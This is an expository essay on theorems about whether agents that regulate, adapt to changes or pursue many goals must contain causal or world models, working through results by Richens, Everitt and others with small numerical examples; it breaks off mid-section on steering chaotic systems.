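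However, v is a forecast of the disturbance, expressed in notches on the dial, and contains no knowledge of what causes the warming. The controller's causal knowledge is still just the rough size and sign of b, which its designer supplied. Even where the internal model principle does require a real model, that model adds prediction to the controller's knowledge of effects, but no knowledge of causal structure.

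### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that holds for every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. Their agents and environments follow fixed rules without randomness, and an agent may see only part of its environment. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that it and its environment never leave once they enter it.

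Take a thermostat whose heater raises the temperature by one degree a minute when it is on, while the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and at 20°C it stays as it is. It then cycles for ever through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can turn this list into beliefs:

| Thermostat | What the observer takes it to believe |
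|---|---|
| On | The room is at 19 or 20 |
| Off | The room is at 20 or 21 |

These beliefs change in a reasonable way. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 with the heater on would expect it to be at 20 or 21 a minute later, and would conclude from a reading of 21 that it was at 21. The thermostat then switches off, and its assigned belief becomes 20 or 21, which is consistent with the reading but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that the goal is being met.

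The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief always amounts to "the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one". Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, and they don't conclude that engineers should start by building models.

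The interpretation is available for every success, so it isn't evidence that the agent has a model in any more demanding sense. An observer has to know how the heater affects the room to write out the thermostat's beliefs, but the thermostat doesn't have to contain that information. It would therefore keep switching in the same way if the heater began to cool the room. A better test is what the agent could do with its supposed beliefs in a different situation, which the theorem doesn't address.

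### How much a controller must observe

Touchette and Lloyd ask how much information a controller needs, without asking what form it takes. Their *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, compares controllers that observe the system with controllers that act blindly. If X is the state of the system before the controller acts and C is the controller's choice of action, then

ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

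The left side is the number of bits by which the controller reduces the system's entropy. ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve with the same actions, from any starting distribution. I(X; C), the mutual information, is the number of bits of information that the controller's choice contains about the state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one more bit.

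Their standard example is a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. A controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither action reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, which stays at one bit. If it can see the switch, it can flip the switch whenever it is up, so the switch always ends up down and the entropy falls to zero. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the controller could press the switch down, it would remove the whole bit without looking, much as the bowl does for the ball.

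In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd apply the bound to controllers that correct an error by the amount they measure. If a temperature could be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and the thermometer shows only which 2-degree band it is in, the reading supplies three bits, so the controller can shrink the range to 2 degrees at best. Controllers need more information in chaotic systems, where small differences grow. If every available action doubles the uncertainty, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that, over repeated steps, only information not already supplied by earlier measurements reduces entropy.

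This bound shows that some kinds of control require information about the present state of the system. Touchette and Lloyd take the effects of each action as given, and I(X; C) doesn't include knowledge of them. Suppose the controller has two buttons, one that flips the switch and one that does nothing, and has no information about which is which. It presses button A when the switch is up and button B when it is down. The switch then always finishes in the down position if A is the button that flips it, and in the up position if B is. Either way, the controller uses one bit of observation and removes one bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows. But if the goal is to have the switch down, the controller has only an even chance of success, because it lacks one bit of knowledge about what its buttons do.

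## Why adapting to a changed world requires a causal model

Telling the controller which button flips the switch would supply its missing bit. It would then succeed every time until an electrician swapped the wires behind the buttons. If it could press a button and observe the result, it would soon detect the change, much as Nussbaum's controller does. But if it had only one attempt, it would have to use a description of the new wiring to work out what each button now does. An agent that must succeed on its first attempt after any change to its surroundings therefore seems to need a model of how those surroundings work.

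Researchers have argued that a causal model helps an agent adapt to a changed world, because the agent needs to update only the few mechanisms that changed. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, studied systems with one cause and one effect and showed that the causal model adapts much faster than a non-causal one when the change is to the cause. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a stronger claim, that any agent that adapts well enough to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model.

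### Three theorems and their assumptions

In their setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some variables in its environment, a few of which it may see before deciding. *Local interventions* change the environment by replacing a variable's value without taking any other variable into account. Fixing a thermometer's reading at 20°C is a local intervention, and so is adding five degrees to its reading. A mixture applies each intervention with some probability, for example by fixing the reading in 30% of cases and leaving it alone in the rest.

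The theorems assume that:

- The agent does well after every mixture of local interventions on all the environment variables, including those it can't see. It also does well when someone hides part of what it normally sees.
- The agent knows which interventions took place.
- It makes only one decision, and this decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects its utility.
- Whoever studies the agent knows its utility function and the list of environment variables, which includes all common causes.
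- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Richens and Everitt call this *domain dependence*. Without it, an agent could do well everywhere by following one fixed rule.
- The environment isn't a finely balanced exception. For example, if a variable makes rainfall more erratic without changing the average, and the agent's expected utility depends only on the average, its decisions can't reveal that variable. An environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being such an exception, so the theorems hold for "almost all" environments.

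The first theorem covers agents that choose optimally after every change. Their choices are enough to identify the causal graph, and every probability in it, for all the variables that influence the utility. The second theorem covers agents with a regret of up to δ after each change. Their choices identify the same probabilities approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An observer who reconstructs the graph from these choices never adds a false arrow but may miss weak influences.

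The third theorem is the converse. Anyone who has the causal graph and its probabilities can work out the best policy after any of these changes, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the probabilities are slightly wrong, the policy's regret will be small.

So in this setting, an agent can do well after every change if and only if its choices encode a causal model. An agent's best choices under interventions almost always determine the effects of those interventions, which complements the causal hierarchy theorem's result that observations almost never do.

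### Reading a causal model from an agent's guesses

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a machine in a locked workshop is running. X is 1 if it is running and 0 if it isn't, and P(X = 1) = 0.8. The agent scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An observer knows the scoring rule but not the probability that the machine is running, and can't see into the workshop.

The observer arranges for the machine's power to fail with probability q, and tells the agent so. This mixes in do(X = 0) with probability q, and the machine now runs with probability

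0.8 × (1 − q)

The agent should guess "running" as long as the probability of "running" is above 0.5, so its best guess switches at q = 0.375. From that switch, the observer can calculate that P(X = 1) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

Let a second variable, Y, be 1 if the workshop has an order to fill. The observer can set Y by placing an order or cancelling all of them, and then look for the switching point again:

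| What the observer sets | Switching point | Probability that the machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 80% |
| Y = 1 (an order) | 0.444 | 90% |
| Y = 0 (no order) | 0.167 | 60% |

The switching point moves when she sets Y, so orders influence whether the machine runs. If Y were instead the machine's hum, it would be just as good a clue to whether the machine was running. But she couldn't start the machine by playing a recording of the hum or stop it by muffling the hum, so the switching point would stay at 0.375 in both cases.

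If there are more variables, the observer changes one at a time and holds all the others fixed, so that only a direct influence on X can move the switching point. She can then work out that the workshop has an order two-thirds of the time, because the machine runs 90% of the time with an order, 60% without one, and 80% overall. If she makes the workshop advertise and this share goes up, she learns that advertising influences orders, even though the agent has only ever guessed whether a machine was running.

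*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition behind this. To keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to account for whatever influences its utility, then whatever influences those things, and so on.

In Richens and Everitt's medical example, two diseases cause pain, and a doctor decides whether to give a painkiller that works better for one than the other. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but each has a cure. An observer could find out how common each disease is, and whether one causes the other, by curing one disease across a population and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

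### Agents that make mistakes

A slightly suboptimal agent may switch at the wrong point. If the workshop agent can have a regret of up to 0.1, it may give either guess whenever the two guesses' expected scores are within 0.1 of each other. It could then switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, and the observer's estimate of the 80% could be anywhere from 73% to 89%. With a regret of at most 0.01, the estimate would be between 79% and 81%.

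An observer can miss an influence that is small compared with the agent's regret. If an order raised the machine's chance of running only from 78% to 82%, the observer couldn't reliably detect the influence from the guesses of an agent with a regret of 0.1. If the permitted regret were 0.5, an agent that tossed a coin for every guess would qualify, and the observer would learn nothing from its guesses.

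Richens and Everitt simulated 1,000 random environments to find out how quickly the error in the recovered model grows with the agent's regret. Each environment had two hidden yes/no variables, one of which influenced the other, and the agent chose between two decisions. It chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret.

The method still found the right direction of influence in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing, when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any change. The errors also appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

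These results suggest that an agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect for its choices to reveal causal structure. But the environment had only two variables and one arrow, and the researchers programmed the agent to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The simulation therefore tests the method of recovering a causal model, not whether trained AI systems have one.

### Robust prediction, but not yet steering

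The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's action doesn't affect the environment, such as guessing whether the machine is running or deciding whether to take an umbrella. So it applies to making robust decisions, but not to steering.

Causal knowledge matters even for pure prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues used carrying an umbrella as an example of a decision that needs only a forecast, but a forecaster who has to stay accurate after a change needs to know about causes. Suppose an agent has to guess the pressure in an espresso machine's boiler, and has seen thousands of gauge readings alongside the true pressure. Someone then tells it that the needle has been forced to zero. If the pressure moves the needle, the agent should ignore the reading, but if the needle sets the pressure, it should guess zero. The past data fit both possibilities equally well, so the agent also needs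 to know which one causes the other.

Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to predict robustly implicitly involves causal discovery, or working out what causes what. A learner can't do this from such data without further assumptions, such as which kinds of equations are plausible. Readings taken after someone changes the boiler pressure could help, even if the learner doesn't know the true pressures, because if the pressure moved the needle, the readings would change too.

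They also write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", and mention AI systems that control the hot plasma in fusion experiments. The 2024 theorem doesn't establish this for plasma control, because it assumes that an agent's actions don't change the system, and a plasma controller's actions change the plasma. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation, but expect that others could remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies their proofs.

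### When actions change the environment

A year later, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) proved a version of this result for agents whose actions affect their environment. "Mediation" means that an action affects the utility through something in the environment. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), sets out the method and its assumptions.

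The method is again to find the point where the agent's best decision switches. In one example, an agent scores 1 if its decision D matches a hidden variable A. The decision influences another variable, B, which may influence A. The observer fixes B at 0 with probability q, and otherwise sets A to 1. The best decision switches at q = 5/7, so P(A = 0 | B = 0) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. When she fixes B at 1 instead, the same calculation gives 0.1, which shows that B influences A. Fixing B stops the decision from influencing A, so while B is fixed, the agent is guessing a variable that its decision doesn't affect.

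Many of the assumptions are the same as in the 2024 theorem. The agent must choose optimally after every mixture of local interventions, and the observer must know the variables and the utility function. The decision must also affect the utility directly, for example because acting itself reduces it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a shorter version of the work, and the workshop version both leave the case of agents with some regret to later research.

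The most important new assumption is that the observer already knows what the action directly affects, what else influences those things, and how probable each outcome is given those influences. In another example, an agent runs a garden sprinkler and is rewarded for wet grass but penalised for using water. The observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The method can then recover how likely rain is in each month.

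So the observer must start with the causal knowledge that matters most for steering. A small example shows why an agent's choices may not reveal all of it. Suppose a lit lamp is worth 1 to an agent and pressing a button costs it 0.1. With one lamp, the button raises the chance of light from 10% to 40%, and with another, from 60% to 90%. If the power fails with probability q, pressing is worthwhile as long as

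0.3 × (1 − q) > 0.1

An optimal agent therefore stops pressing at q = 2/3 with either lamp. Other local interventions on the lamps, such as swapping on and off, don't distinguish the two lamps because they change the benefit of pressing by the same amount for both. We can infer from the agent's choices that the button adds 30 percentage points, but not the probability it adds them to. The agent only needs to know that difference, so this task requires some knowledge of effects but not a complete model.

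For repeated decisions, the workshop version needs a weaker assumption. It treats the previous action as another variable that the observer can set, so she has to know in advance only what an action affects within the same time step. The method then recovers the transition function, which describes how the last state and action lead to the next state and so does include the effects of actions.

The rules of the environment must stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an irrigation system that raises soil moisture in the dry season but makes no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Someone who studied two consecutive rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect moisture. Observers can account for changing rules by adding time to the description of the state or by repeating the procedure for each period, but the agent then has to cope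 with more kinds of change.

In the basic version for repeated decisions, the agent's choice is also judged by the reward in the same time step. The observer learns how one step leads to the next, and could chain these steps to predict further ahead. But this doesn't show what an agent needs to know when its action affects the reward only many steps later.

The method is also too slow for large environments, because the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 30 yes/no variables, there are about a billion combinations of values. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract it in a reasonable time.

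### How much robustness a real agent has

No real agent can handle every local intervention. A yes/no variable allows four: leaving it alone, swapping its values, fixing it at yes, and fixing it at no. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of them. The variables also include hidden common causes, so the agent would have to respond correctly to changes in things it has never observed.

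Richens and Everitt accept this limitation, but expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. The workshop example supports this. An agent that does well when the power fails or the orders change must know how orders affect the machine, but it needn't know about advertising. A sailor who only has to cope with gusts can manage without knowing how a rudder works, though she might need to know if hers broke and she had to steer with an oar.

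Some changes also fall outside the theorems because they aren't interventions on existing variables. The workshop might install a second machine, or the records might start to include only days when something went wrong. An agent could handle every change the theorems cover and still fail after one of these.

### Whether someone has to tell the agent what changed

The theorems assume the agent knows exactly which interventions took place, which makes its task much easier. A real doctor who moves to a new hospital may not know how its patients differ from her old ones.

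Richens and Everitt reply that this makes their result stronger. An agent that does well without a description of the change could also do well with one, by ignoring the description. So an agent without the description needs to know at least everything that an agent with it must know.

That reasoning is correct, but it applies only to agents that succeed without the description. In many tasks no agent can, and causal knowledge, though necessary, is not enough. If nobody told the workshop agent how likely a power failure was, and it had no other evidence, it couldn't know when to switch its guess, however well it understood the machine.

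*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) considers how an agent could work out for itself what has changed. The agent starts with a causal model and a set of possible changes, and assigns a probability to each combination of a change and a current state. After each action, it updates these probabilities using what it observes. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar city could use this method to work out whether it was slipping because of the road surface or a worn part. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on, so those methods still apply.

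Observation can't always identify the change, however. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The results are the same for a fair coin, but a coin that used to land tails every time would now land heads half the time in the first case and every time in the second.

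A doctor can also manage without a description by trying out both treatments in every new clinic. His eventual choices would meet the theorem's conditions, so an observer could extract a causal model from them. But he didn't have that model when he arrived, and he would have to collect the information again in the next clinic.

Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by applying their conclusion to agents that adapt without retraining. Those agents need the information before the change. An agent that can experiment after every change needs much less information in advance, so the theorem matters most where experiments are slow, dangerous or irreversible.

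### Whether the agent uses the model

Even an agent that adapts without practice might not consult a causal model. Richens and Everitt prove that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that either can be calculated from the other, but they don't show how the agent arrives at its choices. Their result still establishes more than the good regulator theorem, which a regulator can satisfy by always giving the same response. Domain dependence rules out such a regulator in Richens and Everitt's setting.

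Like the doctor with the printed table, an agent could guess perfectly in the workshop if it had memorised three switching points: 0.375 normally, 0.444 with an order and 0.167 without one. It would compare q with the right number without calculating a probability. An observer could still work out from its guesses how orders affect the machine. Richens and Everitt say that their result holds whatever the agent's training or design. For that reason, we can't use the result to tell an agent that reasons about causes from one that looks up the answer.

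Memorising becomes harder as the number of possible changes grows. With ten variables and a million combinations of interventions, an agent with limited memory would probably do better to store the mechanisms and calculate its answers from them. This efficiency argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

The difference would show if someone gave the agent a new task, such as guessing whether the workshop has an order. The agent with three memorised numbers would be stuck, even though an observer could calculate from those same numbers that the workshop has an order two-thirds of the time. (A 2025 theorem asks what an agent must know if it has to pursue many different goals.)

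## What pursuing long sequences of goals requires an agent to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to pursue varied goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals with many stages, its choices encode the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The theorem is directly relevant to steering because it covers agents whose actions change the state of their environment.

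It also answers the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without representing it.

### Goals with many stages

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

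A simple goal is a requirement that certain states or actions occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, or may be able to choose between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and alert her. The repair takes a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result. If the repair has ten stages, the goal has a depth of ten.

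The agent's *failure rate*, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within this rate for every goal up to depth n.

Goals with many stages require more knowledge because the probabilities of success at each stage multiply. Suppose a robot can either attempt a ten-stage repair or look for an engineer to do it, which would work 50% of the time. If each stage of the repair works 90% of the time, the whole repair works about 35% of the time, so the robot should look for the engineer. If each stage works 95% of the time, the whole repair works about 60% of the time, so the robot should attempt it. The robot therefore needs to know how likely each stage is to succeed, as well as the best action at each stage.

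### How a choice reveals a probability

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem with either-or goals that force the agent to bet on how often something will happen. Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to do one of two things:

- Press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

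The robot can always get back to the door for another push, so its chance of success depends only on the door and on which button it pressed.

| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after green |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best robot presses green when k is 6 or less and red when it is 7 or more. An observer who sees this switch, and knows nothing else about the door, can conclude that it opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at k = 70, and the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. The observer can recover the whole transition function by doing the same for every state, action and next state.

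If the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, it may press either button whenever the worse one is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true when k is 6 or 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

The robot has to press a button before its first push, so this theorem, like Richens and Everitt's, is about what an agent has to know in advance.

### How accurate the knowledge has to be

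If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, because each push takes two stages and the button takes one. For a door that opens on half of all pushes, the largest possible errors at that depth are:

- With no failures: √(0.5 / 200) = 0.05
- With a failure rate of 0.9: √(0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.16

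So even if the robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible robot, we can infer from its choices that the door opens on between about a third and two-thirds of pushes. Deeper goals can make up for the failures. At a failure rate of 0.9, a goal depth of 2,001 brings the error back down to 0.05.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. Consider a door that breaks once in 1,000 pushes. Even a perfect robot at depth 201 doesn't have to distinguish it from a door that never breaks, because the best bet is that 100 pushes won't break either door. Someone steering outcomes over decades might care most about such rare events.

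Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning that any training method that produces one also teaches it how its environment works. As with the 2024 theorem, the agent might not use this information to plan. But a robot that, like the workshop agent, memorised its switching points would need one for every combination of state, action and next state, and that table would be the transition function expressed in different units. The distinction between storing a model and storing a list of answers therefore matters less here than in the workshop.

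### Recovering the model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience with random actions, using ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

With the deepest test goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. The more experienced agents could also handle deeper goals. The error was roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate was still 0.04, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

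Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. The researchers had built the agents to estimate a model from experience and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent designed without a model would acquire one.

### When an agent can know less

An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need to know the exact probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Suppose a robot has to open a door immediately by pulling one of two levers. Lever A might work 20% of the time and lever B 10%, or the figures might be 90% and 80%. The robot should pull A in both cases, so its choice doesn't show which figures are correct. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices for every one-step goal put no limit on the value of any single transition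 probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good. When actions have different effects, a one-step agent still has to know which one makes its target more likely, but it only has to know enough about the effects to rank the actions.

An agent with a single goal also needs to know far less than the full transition function, even if the goal takes many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that the policy that earns the most reward contains n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. No policy that assigns one fixed action to each state could hold more, because there are only 5²⁰ such policies.

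This is less than 0.025 bits for each of the 2,000 transition probabilities in an environment of that size. The figure depends on which environments were thought possible beforehand. If there was only one, the policy gives no information about it. So an agent needs detailed knowledge because it has to handle many different goals, not because it handles one perfectly.

### New goals and new environments

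The transition function describes the effects of an agent's actions, but not how the variables within one state influence each other. Suppose a barista can turn an espresso machine's heater up or down, and the state consists of the boiler pressure and the gauge reading. She knows that turning up the heater raises both, and she can plan to reach any possible combination of the two. She doesn't need to know whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle sets the pressure, because the transition function could be the same either way. Richens and colleagues argue that nearly all transition functions don't determine the answer to this kind of question.

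An agent that relies on a gauge needs to know which variable influences which if someone else may force the needle to zero. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem applies to agents that do well after such changes, and it shows that their choices reveal this causal structure. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The difference depends on what the agent can do. If forcing the needle were one of the barista's own actions, the transition function would include what happens to the pressure afterwards. An agent with varied goals has to know the influences that its own actions can expose. It may also need to know other influences to cope with changes that other people make. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge the transition function contains.

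Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if an agent enters a new environment without being told which one it is, its memory must also distinguish between environments that call for different actions. Suppose a courier works in two towns with identical squares, and has to turn left at the square in one and right in the other. She loses 10 points for a wrong turn. If her average result in each town is within 1 point of the best possible, she takes the wrong turn at most 10% of the time. The theorem implies that someone who could see only her memory as she reached the square could tell which town she was in at least 90% of the time.

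She doesn't have to remember differences between the towns that don't affect what she should do. A note that reads "left-turn town" would be enough, even though it doesn't explain why she should turn left. To show that the memory also contains the effects of actions, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that it can predict the value of each action for a set of additional test goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

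Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random, stays within its failure rate for every goal, and sees the whole state. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

Nayebi requires only a low failure rate on average across the test goals. If one button gives an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, pressing the worse one a tenth of the time lowers the chance to 74%, which is a failure rate of 0.075. So an agent with a low average failure rate can't often choose a clearly worse option. But deeper goals no longer make up for failures. The theorem's upper bound on the average error never falls below the average failure rate at any depth, since the agent may be very bad at predicting some transitions.

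Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent with a failure rate below 0.5 can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. The limit is 0.5 because an agent that picks between two buttons by tossing a coin always does at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. For a door that opens half the time and goals of depth 201, the largest possible error in the probability inferred from the agent's choices is about 0.07 with no failures and 0.12 at a failure rate of 0.4.

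Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, "the door opens exactly 50 times out of 100" covers about 10²⁹ sequences, one for each possible order. His version compares only two sequences. For the 70% door, the robot might choose between having it open on r pushes in a row and having it stay shut on a single push. Three openings in a row have a 34% chance and four have 24%, while staying shut once has 30%. The robot therefore chooses the openings when r = 3 and the single shut door when r = 4, which shows that the door opens on between 68% and 72% of pushes.

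In his result for hidden states, Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the true state, even if the agent can't observe it. In the extreme case, every state looks the same, and the robot can do no better than press a button and wander at random. It still has to know how the door behaves to press the right button, though it might never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations, an agent in this situation wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities at all.

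In the original proof, too, the goal rewards the robot for betting correctly on how often the door will open. After pressing the button, the robot does nothing to change that frequency. Some ordinary goals involve similar bets, such as whether to repair a machine or find an engineer. But a robot with only one way to reach its goal may have no such bet to make.

Nayebi handles hidden states using only what the agent can observe. He asks the agent to bet on whether certain observations would follow a given series of actions. A single bet shows only whether the agent should put the chance above 50%, so it can't distinguish 60% from 90%. He therefore also has the agent choose between this bet and lotteries with different known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no failures, the typical error is at most 0.05. This recovers predictions about observations but not the hidden mechanism, since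 different mechanisms can produce the same observations.

He also proves that even perfect performance on every test goal doesn't, in general, imply that the agent has counterfactual knowledge. The transition function gives the results of each action separately, so it doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Similarly, the drug trial in which half of each group recovered doesn't show whether the same patients would recover with or without the drug. The goals don't test this knowledge, because each attempt produces only one course of events. The exception is an environment without chance, where knowing what each action does is enough to know what would have happened.

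### Knowledge in pieces

Richens and colleagues' bound suggests that an observer can recover an accurate model even from an agent that usually fails, if the goals are deep enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this often can't work. If an agent responds only to the present state and the goal, and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each stage is only 1% as likely to complete 460 stages in a row.

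A real agent is therefore likely to know some parts of its environment well and others badly. Lu and colleagues look for the transitions where an agent does well on the relevant goals, and prove that its choices accurately encode the probabilities of those transitions. Their method requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, beforehand. So researchers can use it to check an agent's knowledge in a simulator, but not to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

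One test used a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. This suggests that an agent can steer successfully with an incomplete model if the model is accurate where the route depends on it.

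When an agent does badly at a goal, its behaviour doesn't show how the environment works. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a door that is always locked. An observer could make sense of this by imagining a building in which the door often opens. Lu and colleagues prove that, for goals the agent does badly at, one can always construct such a false model, and that the model must be wrong about at least one transition. They also note that poor performance may come from bad planning instead of a wrong model. The robot might know that the door is locked and still fail to work out another route.

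### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can return to any state, so it excludes irreversible mistakes. The proof relies on this assumption because the robot has to push the same door many times. But nobody can release the same species onto an untouched island 100 times. Even the best agent would always fail at a goal that required this, so every agent would meet the theorem's standard.

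An agent facing an irreversible choice may need just as much knowledge. Suppose releasing a predator has some chance of saving a crop, and the alternative is a pesticide that works 60% of the time. To choose well, the agent has to know whether the predator's chance is above 60%. If it has to choose well whatever the pesticide's success rate, it has to know the predator's chance quite precisely. Nayebi's lotteries use the same idea, and they don't require the agent to be able to return to earlier states.

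Irreversible actions also make this knowledge harder to get, because the agent can't learn by repeating them. It has to infer their effects from other evidence, such as trials on similar islands. To do that, it needs some idea of which differences between the islands matter. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in the cases where an agent probably needs causal understanding most.

### Actions that share a cause with their outcomes

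Interpreting the transition function as the effects of actions also requires assuming that no hidden factor influences both the action and what follows. Nayebi allows for some difference between what usually follows an action and what would follow if someone set the action from outside, but any such difference adds directly to the error. For the harmful drug that robust patients were more likely to take, the difference would be 0.15.

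Confounding can mislead even an agent that chooses its own actions, if the goals it is given depend on something it can't see that also affects the outcome. Suppose a hospital robot gives a drug whenever a manager asks it to, and she asks only when a patient looks robust, which the robot can't see. In the robot's experience, 70% of patients recover after taking the drug. If a new manager asks for the drug for everybody, only 45% recover. Richens and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because the agents learned from random actions, which amounts to a randomised trial.

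### Many stages and long waits

A goal's depth is the number of stages it has, however long they take. Pushing a door 100 times might take ten minutes and has a depth of 201, whereas "eventually restore the forest" might take a century and has a depth of 1. The theorem requires more accurate knowledge as depth grows, so it has little bearing on an agent with a single aim in the distant future.

In the theorem's setting, an agent pursuing a long sequence of goals may need no knowledge. If there are finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, wandering at random will eventually take it to any state it wants. A goal of reaching a state "eventually" has no deadline, so this counts as complete success. Cifuentes relies on the same fact in his result for hidden states, and warns that the result might be false if agents were penalized for being slow.

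An agent with a deadline needs some knowledge, though it may not need much. Suppose a robot has to reach the far end of a corridor 100 steps long, and can move forwards or back. If it moves at random, it will take about 10,000 steps on average. If it knows which action moves it forwards, it will take 100.

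## Steering a distant outcome when the path cannot be forecast

Once the corridor robot had learned which action moved it forwards, it could forecast every step of its walk. Most of what people want to steer over decades is less orderly. In a *chaotic* system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until a long-range forecast is useless, even if the system follows a fixed rule with no randomness. People can still steer some chaotic systems towards a distant outcome with small nudges, and they never have to look more than one step ahead to choose each nudge.

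### Holding a chaotic population still

The *logistic map* is a simple rule that biologists use as a rough model of an insect population. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the most the habitat could hold, and let r be a growth rate. Next year's population is

x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

If r is 3.9, the population rises and falls chaotically. Suppose the true population is 0.200 and someone counts it as 0.201:

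| Year | True population | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

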